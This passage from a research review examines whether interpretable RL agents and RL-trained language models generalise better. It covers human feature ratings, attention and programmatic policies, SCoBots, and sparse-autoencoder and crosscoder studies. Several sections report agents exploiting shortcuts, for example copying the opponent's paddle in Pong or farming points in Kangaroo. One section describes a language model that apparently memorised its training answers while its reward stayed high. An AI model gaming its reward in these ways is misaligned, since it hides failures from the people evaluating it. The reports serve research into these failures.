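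Colin and colleagues replaced the choice with two other tasks. Participants saw examples of a sparse autoencoder feature and either clicked where they expected it to respond in a new image or described it in words. Clicks were scored on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Descriptions received two scores, one for how well they matched the feature's images and one for how closely different people's descriptions agreed. The analysis used 13,400 responses from 377 people on six vision transformers. Two were trained on labelled photographs, and the other four were foundation models, which are trained on broad data for use in many tasks.

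| Model | Clicks | Match with images | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (labelled, smaller) | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 |
| ViT-B (labelled) | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, the model of the same size trained on labelled data. People judged their own understanding poorly. They were most confident about DINOv2, which came last on two of the three measures.

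Six models are too few to support Colin and colleagues' conclusion that interpretability is unrelated to performance. The correlation between click scores and classification accuracy was −0.48, with a rough 95% interval from −0.9 to 0.5, so a strong positive link is unlikely. The best predictor of click scores was how tightly a feature's response concentrates in one part of the image, with a correlation of 0.91. Zimmermann and colleagues had found no reliable relationship of this kind across individual units, so it may hold only for averages over whole models, or only for autoencoder features.

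The testing methods are more applicable to agents than the results are. The image models differ in their training data and objectives as well as in their performance, and their accuracy on new photographs does not measure a generalisation gap. However, a test that asks people to click on a location would suit a feature that detects buzzsaws, but not one that marks the end of a memorised route.

### Sample size and controls for a test on agents

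To find a correlation of size $r$ with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about

$$n = 3 + \left(\frac{2.8}{\operatorname{artanh} r}\right)^2$$

agents. That is 29 agents for a correlation of 0.5 and 85 for one of 0.3. Hilton and colleagues rated two agents at each number of training levels.

Noise in the ratings raises these numbers. Zimmermann and colleagues calculated that they needed about 84 units per network and 30 responses per unit to detect a 10-point difference between two networks, which took 63 people per network. The CoinRun network has 144 convolutional channels, so rating 84 units is feasible. A pilot by Colin and colleagues suggests that covering many features is better than questioning people repeatedly about a few. With five responses per channel, about 11 people could rate an agent, and its average score would have an error of roughly 2.5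 points. If the agents' true averages typically differ from the mean by 5 points, detecting a correlation of 0.3 would take about 108 agents and 1,130 people. If they differ by only 2 points, it would take about 227 agents.

All the agents should train on the same number of levels. In CoinRun, 500 would be a good number, because agents trained on that many complete about 80% of new levels, which leaves room for some to do better than others. Varying the learning rate or weight decay would widen the spread of success rates, but those settings would then have to be included among the baselines. The researchers should save each agent at the same training score and test it on about 10,000 new levels, which measures its success rate to within about 0.4 percentage points.

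Raters should see patches from a common pool of frames, without a graph of the value estimate. They should predict where or when a feature responds, not judge whether the feature is sensible. Some trials should use uninformative examples to measure the chance level for each agent. The researchers should fix the number of agents in advance.

Researchers could then fit two models to half the agents, one using the training score, training settings and weight statistics, and the other using these plus the ratings. The ratings are useful if the second model better predicts how well the other half generalise. Running the same agents on levels where the coin has been moved would show whether ratings made on ordinary levels also predict goal misgeneralisation.

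## Does making an agent more interpretable improve its generalisation?

A correlation between interpretability ratings and test scores would not show that one causes the other, even in a large, well-controlled study. Researchers can test this more directly by forcing an agent to make its decisions in a readable form and comparing it with an ordinary network in a changed environment. Several groups have done this, and most report that the readable agents generalise better. However, a readable form usually also discards most of the input, and a person often chooses what to keep. Either change could help an agent generalise even if nobody could understand its decisions.

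### Ten patches of the screen

Tang, Nguyen and Ha (2020), in *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents*, built an agent that has to pick out a few small parts of the screen and ignore the rest. It cuts a 96 by 96 image into 529 overlapping patches, each 7 pixels square, and computes

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{(XW_k)(XW_q)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right).$$

Each row of $X$ lists the $d = 147$ colour values of one patch, and $W_k$ and $W_q$ are learned. The softmax turns each row of $A$ into positive numbers that add up to 1. Tang and colleagues treat these numbers as votes for the patches and add up each column. For example, with three patches and the rows (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.5, 0.2), the column totals are 0.6, 2.0 and 0.4, so the second patch ranks highest. The agent keeps the ten patches with the highest totals and passes only their positions to a small recurrent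 controller.

The whole network has 3,667 parameters. Ordinary gradient methods can't easily train the step that selects ten patches, so the researchers used an evolution strategy, which tries many variants of the weights and moves towards the ones that score best. The agent trained on CarRacing, a driving game with randomly generated tracks. The researchers then changed the colours of the road and grass, added black bars at the sides of the screen, or put a red blob in the background. The table gives average scores over 100 episodes. The two world-model agents compress each image into a short code and predict what comes next.

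| Agent | Original | Changed colours | Black bars | Red blob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention agent | 914 | 866 | 900 | 898 |
| PPO | 865 | 505 | 615 | 855 |
| World model, trained in stages | 901 | 655 | 166 | 446 |
| World model, evolved as a whole | 859 | 442 | 675 | 833 |

Attention did not lower the agent's score in the original game, and the agent lost at most about 5% of its score in the altered ones. PPO lost 42% when the colours changed and 29% with the black bars, but with the red blob it did about as well as the attention agent.

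The agents differ in more than interpretability. The PPO agent has about 446,000 parameters and was trained by a different method. The evolved world model did badly with changed colours, so evolution alone can't explain the attention agent's advantage, but that model also differs in size, with 4.7 million parameters. The attention agent's controller receives no colours, so a new shade of grass can affect it only by changing which patches the agent selects. This protection doesn't depend on anyone looking at the patches.

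Like saliency maps, the selected patches don't show how the agent uses what they highlight. In a second game, where the agent has to dodge fireballs, it often selected the portrait on the panel at the bottom of the screen. Tang and colleagues suspect that it used the portrait as a fixed point for judging distances, but the patches can't confirm this.

In *Pay Attention to What and Where?*, Pham and Cangelosi produced attention masks that line up more precisely with the objects on the screen. Their agent scored about as well as an ordinary network on 57 Atari games. They judged the masks by eye and did not measure scores in altered games.

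### Training an agent to rely on fewer pixels

Saliency-guided Q-networks receive the whole image, but training pushes them to depend on less of it. Bertoin, Zouitine and colleagues (2022), in *Look where you look! Saliency-guided Q-networks for generalization in visual Reinforcement Learning*, started from soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm whose critic estimates the future reward $Q(s,a)$ of taking action $a$ in situation $s$. They added two steps:

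1. A gradient-based saliency map ranks the pixels by their effect on $Q$. A mask $m$ keeps the highest-ranked ones, and training penalises any change in the estimate when the mask hides the rest:

$$L_C = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Q(s,a) - Q(s \odot m, a)\big)^2\Big].$$

2. The original image is blended with a random photograph, and the network learns to predict the original image's mask from the blend.

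The agents trained for 500,000 steps on five simulated control tasks, such as walking and balancing a pole, always against the same background. In the easier test, a video replaced the background. In the harder one, the video also replaced the ground and the shadows. These are the average scores over the five tasks:

| Training method | Training scene | Easier test | Harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
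| SAC | 543 | 321 | 126 |
| SAC with the penalty | 781 | 647 | 362 |
| SAC with mask prediction | 940 | 789 | 375 |
| Both | 938 | 906 | 747 |

Both additions also improved performance in the training scene, so some of the gain over plain SAC may come from better learning. Comparing the last two rows avoids this problem because their training scores are almost equal, and adding the penalty still doubled the score on the harder test. The random photographs don't explain the whole gain either, because a competing method called SVEA, which also mixes photographs into its training images, averaged only 468 on that test.

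This is good evidence that making an agent depend on fewer pixels can improve generalisation, but weaker evidence that making it more readable can. The penalty makes the network depend less on the background, which would both sharpen the saliency map and improve performance when the background changes. Bertoin and colleagues judged the sharpness from examples and did not test whether people could use the maps to predict the agent's actions.

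### Named objects and the opponent's paddle

A concept bottleneck forces information through a layer in which every number has a name. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built agents called SCoBots that use two such layers:

1. A detector lists the objects on the screen with their properties, such as position and size.
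2. Fixed formulas calculate relations, such as the distance between two objects or the speed of one.
3. A small neural network learns by PPO to choose actions from these numbers.
4. An algorithm copies the network's behaviour into a decision tree, which chooses each action through a series of yes-or-no tests.

A person can follow the tests that lead to a decision. In Skiing, for example, one agent turned right because its horizontal distance to the left-hand flag was more than 15 pixels.

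When Delfosse and colleagues read the tree of a SCoBot trained on Pong, they found that it chose its moves mainly from the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This led them to examine the opponent, whose paddle follows the ball with a slight delay. In 100,000 frames of random play, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation of 0.996, so an agent can play well by copying the opponent's height. The ball also flickers, which may make the paddle more reliable to track.

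Saliency maps had not revealed this. For ordinary networks trained on Pong, they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as expected of an agent that follows the ball. To find out what the agents relied on, the researchers made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing. In the normal game, where the maximum score is 21, the ordinary network had scored 16.4 and the SCoBot 17.2. With the opponent hidden, both scored about the same as random play.

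Delfosse and colleagues then removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained new SCoBots. These scored 17.5 in the normal game and could also play when the opponent was invisible. The repair therefore did not reduce training performance.

The readable tree revealed the shortcut but was as vulnerable to it as the unreadable network, so readability did not improve generalisation by itself. Generalisation improved after people read the tree, recognised the problem and removed the misleading information. Any policy trained without that information would be unable to copy the opponent, whether or not it was readable. Delfosse and colleagues also changed the training signal instead of the policy's form, and report that agents given an extra reward for staying level with the ball learned not to rely on the opponent.

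Reading the policy was still useful because the researchers learned from it what to test. In CoinRun, someone had to think of moving the coin before they could test its effect. The shortcut in Pong had gone unnoticed even though Pong is one of the most familiar games in the field.

Human guidance also explains some of the SCoBots' scores in other games. In Skiing, the readable form alone again made no difference, as the ordinary network and the unguided SCoBot both averaged −23,004. A guided SCoBot with extra rewards for approaching the flags and for speed averaged −6,530.

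It is hard to judge from these experiments how much performance an agent loses by being readable. SCoBots did about as well as ordinary networks or better in most of the nine games, although the guided version scored 69.0 in Boxing against the network's 90.3. But the SCoBots received almost perfect object positions from the console's memory, while the ordinary networks had to learn from pixels. The networks were also weak in some games. In Kangaroo, the network scored 790, but the same design scored 13,297 on an older version of the game environment.

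Decision trees also depend more than neural networks on being given calculated relations between objects. When Delfosse and colleagues removed these relations, the trees did worse in six games, while neural networks that received the same object lists did noticeably worse in only one. A network can compute the distance between two objects from their positions, but a tree that tests one number at a time can't do this directly.

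### Atari games made easier

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested many more changes of this kind. Their tool, HackAtari, alters games by overwriting values in the console's memory. Most changes make a game easier or only change its colours, so added difficulty is unlikely to explain a large fall in score. About 130 people practised an original game for 10 to 15 minutes and then played the original and an altered version. They scored higher than on the original in 13 of the 15 altered games.

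The table shows how three kinds of neural network did in four of these games. All the networks had trained only on the original games, most for 200 million frames. DQN is an early deep reinforcement learning method, and IMPALA is an actor-critic method with a larger network.

| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent stands still while the ball approaches the agent | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
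| Freeway, all cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 31 → 7.6 | 33 → 35 |
| Boxing, player coloured red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Kangaroo, no enemies | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |

In Freeway the player only has to cross a road, which is trivial when the cars don't move. In Kangaroo the player is supposed to climb to her captured joey, but Delfosse and colleagues had found that agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch monkeys for points. That habit would explain why the agents score almost nothing once the monkeys are gone.

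To compare agents across games, Blüml and colleagues calculated the change in score relative to random play:

$$\text{change} = \frac{(M' - R') - (M - R)}{|M - R|},$$

where $M$ and $M'$ are the agent's scores in the original and altered games, and $R$ and $R'$ are those of a random policy. If random play scores −20.7 in both versions of Pong, PPO's change is (5.7 − 38.7)/38.7, or −85%, while IMPALA's is only −10%.

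SCoBots had the smallest overall drop in score of any agent, at 20%, and lost less than 30% in nine of the 15 games that people had also played. This is the best evidence for readable policies on Atari. But the drop is relative to each agent's score on the unaltered games, so it doesn't show which agent played the altered games best.

Some of the other agents in the comparison serve as a useful control. They were neural networks that received a list of objects, or an image with the background removed, instead of the full screen. They were hard to read, but like the SCoBots they were largely unaffected by changes of colour. This advantage therefore comes from the input and does not require a readable policy. When the rules or the behaviour of other characters changed, the performance of most object-based agents, including SCoBots, still dropped by a large amount.

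IMPALA, an ordinary network trained on pixels, lost little performance when the opponent in Pong stood still, which shows that an agent can avoid a shortcut without being interpretable. Blüml and colleagues suggest that the way IMPALA collects data and updates its policy may be responsible, but they did not test this. However, IMPALA failed as badly as the other agents in Boxing and Kangaroo.

### Programs that drive racing cars

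Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, represented policies as short programs. They trained a neural network to drive in TORCS, a racing simulator, and recorded what it did in many situations. They then searched for a program that chose similar actions. When they ran the program, it reached situations that the network hadn't, so they added these to the recorded situations and searched again.

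One of the programs sets the accelerator from the engine speed $h$. It aims for a reading of 0.44 if the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track and 0.40 if it isn't. With $e_t$ as the difference between the target and the current reading, the output is

$$3.97\,e_t + 0.01\sum_i e_i + 48.79\,(h_{t-1} - h_t),$$

where the sum covers a fixed number of recent readings. This is a standard control formula that responds to the present error, the accumulated error and the latest change. An engineer could read it and see that the car drives slightly faster in the middle of the track.

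The programs completed laps on tracks they had not trained on, while the networks crashed. The readable form seemed to have improved generalisation. In a follow-up, *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Verma, Le and colleagues also kept the network close to policies that a program can express.

Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected a simpler cause, which was that the programs drove more slowly. To test this, they retrained the networks with a different reward. At each step the reward is

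$$\beta V\cos\theta - |V\sin\theta| - V|d|,$$

where $V$ is the car's speed, $\theta$ is its angle to the track and $d$ is its distance from the centre line. For a car pointing straight along the track, this simplifies to $V(\beta - |d|)$. The original experiments used $\beta = 1$, so extra speed paid off unless $|d|$ was greater than 1. With $\beta = 0.5$, speed costs reward as soon as $|d|$ is greater than 0.5, which encourages the network to slow down whenever it can't stay near the centre.

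The table gives lap times in minutes and seconds, or the average distance at which the networks crashed. Each percentage is the share of the cautious networks that completed the new track.

| Track | Program | Network, original reward | Network, cautious reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | crashed, 1,608 m | 1:48 (76%) |
| E-Road | 1:51 | crashed, 1,902 m | 1:54 (69%) |
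| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | crashed, 1,688 m | 3:13 (100%) |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | crashed, 3,232 m | 2:46 (100%) |

On the training tracks, the readable programs were 7 and 49 seconds slower than the original networks. Changing one number in the reward allowed most of the networks to generalise too, and those trained on Aalborg were faster than the programs on all three tracks.

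The cautious networks were less reliable to train. Only 13 of 30 learned to complete G-Track-1 and 4 of 15 learned Aalborg, and Rajabpour and colleagues tested only these on new tracks. The 100% figure therefore comes from the four networks that learned Aalborg. They also did not show that faster programs would crash, although they expect this. Still, the original comparison did not separate the effect of the policy's form from the effect of its driving speed.

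### Giving networks the same information as programs

Rajabpour and colleagues also tested whether programs generalise because they receive less information. They used Karel, a set of tasks in which a robot moves around a grid. Earlier work had compared readable programs for these tasks, which only check the squares next to the robot, with a network that receives the whole grid as input. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a small, fully connected network the same local checks as the programs. They also gave it the robot's last action, because the local checks alone don't show whether a robot on a staircase is going up or down.

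All the agents were trained on grids of at most 12 by 12 and then played on grids of 100 by 100. The scores below are listed from small grids to large, and the maximum score is 1.

| Task | Program | Network, whole grid | Network, local checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Maze | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| TopOff | 0.81 → 0.21 | 0.32 → 0.01 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
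| FourCorner | 0.45 → 0.45 | 0.29 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Harvester | 0.45 → 0.00 | 0.90 → 0.00 | 0.59 → 0.04 |

The attention and saliency experiments lack this control, which restricts the information without making the policy readable. The network with local checks did at least as well as the program on every large grid, and much better on two. The readable programs failed completely on the large Harvester grid. Local information can be enough to learn a policy that works at any size. For example, a robot that sees only the neighbouring squares in a maze can learn to follow the right-hand wall.

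The improvement came from combining a local view with a simpler network design that was easier to train. The local view wasn't enough on its own, since a recurrent network that also had one did badly on the large grids and often failed to learn the small ones.

In a parking task, readable policies had a much smaller generalisation gap than DQN networks, but mainly because they did badly in training. The agent has to drive out of a space between two parked cars, and the test spaces are tighter than those in training. The readable policies were state machines with rules such as "drive forward and left until the car in front is too close, then reverse". Their success rate fell from 26% in training to 16% in the test, while that of the networks fell from 86% to 18%, so the two were about equal on the test. However, two of the 30 state machines solved every test case, and none of the 15 networks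 did.

Rajabpour and colleagues argue that programs should have an advantage over networks when a task needs something networks struggle to learn, such as keeping an orderly list of places still to visit. They made a maze with few walls to follow and asked a language model to write and improve Python programs for it. The model produced breadth-first search, a textbook method for finding shortest paths, which solved both 20-by-20 and 100-by-100 mazes. A recurrent network's average scores on the two sizes were 0.09 and 0.11.

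The program did succeed on the larger maze, but its comparison with the network is uneven. The network never learned the small maze, so its low score on the large one isn't a failure to generalise. The language model had probably seen breadth-first search many times in its training data. The search also assumes that the agent can jump between distant squares, which a robot walking through the maze can't do.

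### Testing the readable form by itself

SCoBots would allow a more direct test because each decision tree is a copy of a neural network that receives the same named quantities. Running both in many altered games would change only the form of the policy and keep the information, reward and training experience the same. A perfect copy would behave identically to its network everywhere, so any difference in generalisation would have to come from places where the copy is inexact.

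A small tree might generalise better than the network it came from if it leaves out a minor dependence on the opponent's paddle, or worse if it leaves out a rule that matters only in rare situations. A researcher could compare trees of several sizes and ask people to predict each tree's next action, since a tree with thousands of branches is not much easier to understand than a network. If smaller trees were easier to predict but generalised no better than their networks, that would be strong evidence that the benefits reported so far come from the choice of information and the training signal.

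## Language models trained by reinforcement learning

The game and robot agents described so far started from random weights, so all of their features came from training on the task. A language model starts reinforcement learning with many features that a person could name, which it acquired while learning to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous amount of text. Its policy is the probability it gives to each possible next token. The question is which existing features reinforcement learning strengthens or weakens, and whether it adds any new ones.

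Most of the studies below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same question, a program scores each one, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. If two of eight answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25. Each correct answer then has an advantage of 0.75 and each incorrect one −0.25, before GRPO divides these by the rewards' standard deviation. GRPO uses the group average instead of a critic, so there is no value function, and researchers can't choose features by their effect on a value estimate the way Hilton and colleagues did in CoinRun.

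### Features that change when a model learns mathematics

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, trained two models on about 47,000 maths problems. One copy of each model learned by GRPO, with a reward that depended only on the final answer. Another copy learned by supervised fine-tuning on full solutions written by a larger model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on maths problems (MATH500) and on five sets of questions about science, medicine and everyday knowledge.

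| Question set | Qwen3-4B base | Fine-tuned | RL | Qwen2.5-7B base | Fine-tuned | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 26.0 | 68.4 | 77.0 | 40.0 | 69.2 | 71.4 |
| OpenBookQA | 23.6 | 25.8 | 27.2 | 28.4 | 26.4 | 32.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20.1 | 19.6 | 50.5 | 77.6 | 30.1 | 76.1 |
| HeadQA | 31.7 | 31.2 | 32.7 | 33.7 | 31.2 | 36.1 |
| SciQ | 78.5 | 51.8 | 89.5 | 86.9 | 79.4 | 90.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 36.0 | 34.4 | 39.3 | 41.9 | 37.0 | 42.5 |

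Reinforcement learning beat fine-tuning on every set, but its gains over the base model outside maths were mostly small. For the 7B model they ranged from −1.5 to 4.4 points. The only very large gain was the 4B model's 30 points on CommonsenseQA. Its base version had scored 20.1%, about the same as guessing among five options, so the trained model may have learned how to answer this kind of question rather than anything about the subject.

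To compare the models' features, Shi and colleagues used a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on the activations of two models at once. It learns a single list of features but gives each feature a separate direction in each model. If $d_k^{\text{base}}$ and $d_k^{\text{tuned}}$ are the directions of feature $k$, the score

$$\frac{\lVert d_k^{\text{tuned}}\rVert_1}{\lVert d_k^{\text{base}}\rVert_1 + \lVert d_k^{\text{tuned}}\rVert_1}$$

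is 0.5 for a feature that both models share equally and close to 1 for one that belongs almost entirely to the tuned model. Most features scored around 0.5 after either kind of training. Fine-tuning also produced a substantial number above 0.8, while reinforcement learning produced very few near either extreme. A crosscoder fitted to all three models at once showed the same contrast, and so did a similar experiment with a Llama model.

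Shi and colleagues attribute the contrast to the training method alone, but fine-tuning used a learning rate 50 times higher, which would tend to change a network more. The fine-tuned models also imitated another model's writing, whereas the others learned from their own answers. Matching the learning rates, or fine-tuning each model on its own correct answers, would help separate these causes.

They also report that the most distinctive features settled early in fine-tuning but kept changing during reinforcement learning. This result is harder to assess because they trained a new crosscoder for each checkpoint. As they point out elsewhere, separately trained crosscoders can number their features differently, and they don't explain how they matched features between checkpoints.

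### Switching the features off and on

To find features responsible for generalisation, Shi and colleagues took the non-maths questions that the base model got wrong and the reinforcement-learning model got right. For each question set, they measured how much more active each feature was in the reinforcement-learning model at the last token of the input. They kept only the features whose increase was at least 20% of the largest increase on all five sets, which left 50 in the 4B model and 16 in the 7B model.

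They set these features to zero in the reinforcement-learning models, and separately fixed them at a high value in the base models. They did not use LogiQA (logic puzzles) or PIQA (physical common sense) to choose the features. The table shows the change in the percentage of correct answers.

| Question set | Zeroed, 4B | Zeroed, 7B | Amplified, 4B | Amplified, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | −46.2 | −21.9 | +36.3 | +12.5 |
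| CommonsenseQA | −43.9 | −24.4 | +36.0 | +24.4 |
| HeadQA | −21.2 | −23.8 | +21.2 | +14.3 |
| SciQ | −14.0 | −44.4 | +38.0 | +55.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | −33.3 | −20.0 | +33.3 | +40.0 |
| LogiQA (unseen) | −24.5 | −24.0 | +23.3 | +24.0 |
| PIQA (unseen) | −17.6 | −11.8 | +28.2 | +32.9 |

These numbers cover only questions that the base model got wrong and the reinforcement-learning model got right. Any disturbance can therefore only lower the reinforcement-learning model's score from 100% or raise the base model's score from 0%. On OpenBookQA, which has four options, a model that switched at random from its wrong answer to another option would be right a third of the time. The measured gains were 36.3 and 12.5 points. PIQA has only two options, so changing a wrong answer always makes it right. The gains there show that amplification changed about 30% of the answers, but not that it improved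 the model's judgement.

Shi and colleagues don't report a control with randomly chosen features, which would show how much of the effect comes from disturbance alone. They also don't report whether amplification spoils answers that the base model already had right. The features have an effect on question sets that weren't used to select them, but the scoring there has the same flaw.

*Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues, 2026) also shows why such controls are needed. The paper examines a 3B model trained by reinforcement learning to call external tools. Strengthening one feature raised the share of prompts on which the model named a valid tool by 65 percentage points, in the best of several settings on 40 prompts. But replacing the model's activations with a crosscoder's approximate copy, without strengthening any feature, raised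 the model's success from 19% to 50% on average. A large improvement after an intervention is therefore weak evidence of what a particular feature means. Shportko and colleagues did compare other groups of features, but the group reserved for the base model could not affect the trained model by design, so that comparison was a check of their code, not a random control.

### One set of features for the whole of training

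In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), Du, Tang and colleagues pooled activations from a 1.5B-parameter model before training and at 12 later checkpoints, then trained one sparse autoencoder on all of them. Its 12,288 features keep the same directions throughout, so the researchers could follow changes in each feature's average activation from start to finish without matching features between checkpoints.

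Only about ten features changed substantially. Changes were largest near the output. The maximum change at layer 27 of 28 was more than four times the maximum at layer 6. The features that grew stronger responded to arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks, the start of a new step and the symbols that mark off formulas. Those that weakened responded to content such as the objects and units in a problem. About 86% of the strengthening happened in the first 50 of 600 training steps.

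This suggested that the model was mainly learning how to present its answers. The reward required a correct answer in a specified format, such as between two tags, so Du and colleagues graded answers both with and without the format requirement. They also added the directions of the strengthened features to the base model's activations. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model | Correct in any format | Correct and in the required format | Used the required format |
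|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 27.5 | 5.0 | 9.2 |
| Base with features added | 33.3 | 19.2 | 60.0 |
| After reinforcement learning | 30.8 | 17.5 | 53.3 |

By the strict standard, training more than tripled the model's score, but most of the gain came from the format. Adding the features had a similar effect, but adding random directions did not. The confidence intervals imply that the test had about 120 questions, so the small differences in the first column could easily be due to chance. Ordinary prompting can produce a similar gain. In a separate evaluation, a few worked examples raised the base model's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 39.6% to 74.8%, compared with 76.0% for the trained model without examples. On the harder MATH-500, examples raised the base model's score only from 36.0% to 45.2%, while the trained model reached 61.4%.

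Longer training seems to have improved accuracy as well as format. After another 2,000 steps, 40.8% of answers were correct regardless of format, compared with 30.0% for the base model. If this test also had 120 questions, that is 13 more correct answers.

Du and colleagues then tested whether a related base model could already solve the problems that training appeared to fix. They took 29 GSM8K problems that the trained model got right and the base model got wrong when it always chose the most probable token. When they sampled 64 answers to each problem from the base model, at least one was correct for all 29. The base model solved these fairly easy problems in 23.5% of single attempts, so the result doesn't show that training never enables a model to solve new problems.

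They also identified a small group of features involved in arithmetic. Removing these features from the trained model lowered its accuracy on GSM8K, counting correct answers in any format, from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing random groups of the same size had almost no effect. Holding the features at a high value in the base model raised its accuracy by only 6 points, compared with 34 points for reinforcement learning. The trained model therefore relies on these features for arithmetic, but activating them is not enough to reproduce what it learned. The results were clear in the 1.5B model but inconclusive in the 3B and 7B models.

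The fixed set of features left 52% of the variance in the activations unexplained before training and 54% afterwards, so a new feature could lie in the unexplained part. It also can't track a feature whose direction gradually rotates. Du and colleagues fitted the set to the last token of each question, although much of the model's computation happens while it writes its answer. The abstract mentions a synthetic test of whether reinforcement learning can create new features, but the paper reports no results from it.

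In one of their longer runs, the model's answers to its training problems shrank from 205 tokens to 9 while its reward stayed high, which could mean that it had memorised the answers. On new problems it still wrote solutions of normal length, and the arithmetic features stayed active, so someone who examined the model only on new problems would not have noticed the change.

### Better play without more readable concepts

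The results on formatting may be specific to maths tests. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) trained three small language models to play noughts and crosses. The base models chose the best move in at most 8% of positions even when forced to use the required format, while the trained models did so in 27% to 76%. Format therefore explains little of the improvement in this game.

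Linear probes showed almost no change. In the best model, probes for whose turn it was and for the stage of the game had an AUROC of 1.000 both before and after training, where chance is 0.5. The AUROC for the strategic situation, such as whether a player had to block, went from 0.861 to 0.856, and for symmetry between boards it went from 0.686 to 0.684. These scores therefore do not measure how much better the model had learned to play.

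The arrangement of the activations did change. In a two-dimensional map of the middle layer, the stage of the game became much more prominent and whose turn it was became less prominent. Nagar and Tan conclude that the gains came from the model relying more on information already in the prompt. Their own interventions make this doubtful, because pushing the middle-layer activations along the "whose turn" direction left the model's moves unchanged. But copying late-layer activations from another board made the model choose that board's best move in 66 of 100 cases, compared with 12 when the activations came from an unrelated board.

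Probes of the models perfectly separated impossible boards from legal ones, but the models still responded to the impossible boards with ordinary moves, so they didn't act on this information.

### Varying the environments

None of these experiments tests the diversity hypothesis, because none compares the features of models trained on more and less varied data. Nagar and Tan came closest by training models on two versions of their data, one of which kept all rotations and reflections of a test board out of training. The learning curves were almost the same, but Nagar and Tan did not compare how readable the two sets of models were.

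Several other groups have varied the training environments without looking at features. For language models, an environment is usually a kind of task with a program that checks the result. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) built 400 environments, including sorting, Sudoku and integration. They trained four models on sets of 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments, each set containing the smaller ones, and tested them on 50 others. All four models did better on the unseen environments as the training set grew. Every environment can generate unlimited problems, so the improvement came from having more kinds of problem. Adding environments is therefore more like varying the position of the coin in CoinRun than like adding levels.

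*Agent-World* (2026) reports a similar trend for models that use tools. As the number of training environments rose from 0 to 1,978, the average score in four test domains rose from 18.4% to 38.5%, with smaller gains after 500. The evidence from two other papers is weaker. *EnvFactory* (2026) reports diminishing returns because going from 50 to 75 environments helped more than going from 75 to 85, but the first step added 25 environments and the second added only 10. *Forge* (2026) reports a score on unfamiliar tasks of 53.0 after training on three tasks and 53.6 after training on ten, and it attributes the gain to task diversity, but a difference that small could be chance.

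Training in a single environment can also make a model worse elsewhere. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained 3B and 7B models in each of five environments and tested them in all five. The models' scores rose by an average of 51 and 41 points respectively in the training environment, but by only about 3 points in the others. After training in BabyAI, a grid world, the 7B model's score in an online shop fell from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues suggest that the model had come to depend on the list. They based this on the model's transcripts, but it is also a claim about the model's internals that an intervention could test.

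Counting environments measures diversity no better than counting levels does. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) defines diversity as broad, non-redundant coverage of tasks, states, tools and wording. *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026) argues for comparing environments by the abilities they require instead of by the wording of their descriptions. By that standard, two shopping sites that sell different products might add little variety.

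Two studies come close to combining varied training with an examination of the model's internals. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) compares training on one task with training on several, and finds that the updates from reinforcement learning form separate clusters for different tasks. These clusters describe how training changes the weights, not which human-readable features the model has. In an Othello experiment described in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a model trained on random games passed tests of whether its world model was coherent, while one trained on championship games failed. This fits the idea that varied data leads to more general structure, but the models learned by predicting moves in recorded games, not by reinforcement learning.

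We found no experiment that varies the training environments and also inspects the resulting features, so the diversity hypothesis is untested for language models trained by reinforcement learning. The hypothesis would also need rewording for these models, because text is already enormously varied and most readable features exist before this training starts. A testable version is that training on more kinds of environment strengthens features useful in many of them, while training on one strengthens features specific to it. Researchers could test this with the nested sets used by Zeng and colleagues, by fitting one sparse autoencoder to the base model and all the trained versions, then checking whether the features that grew stronger are also active in the 50 unseen environments.

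### Invented buttons on live websites

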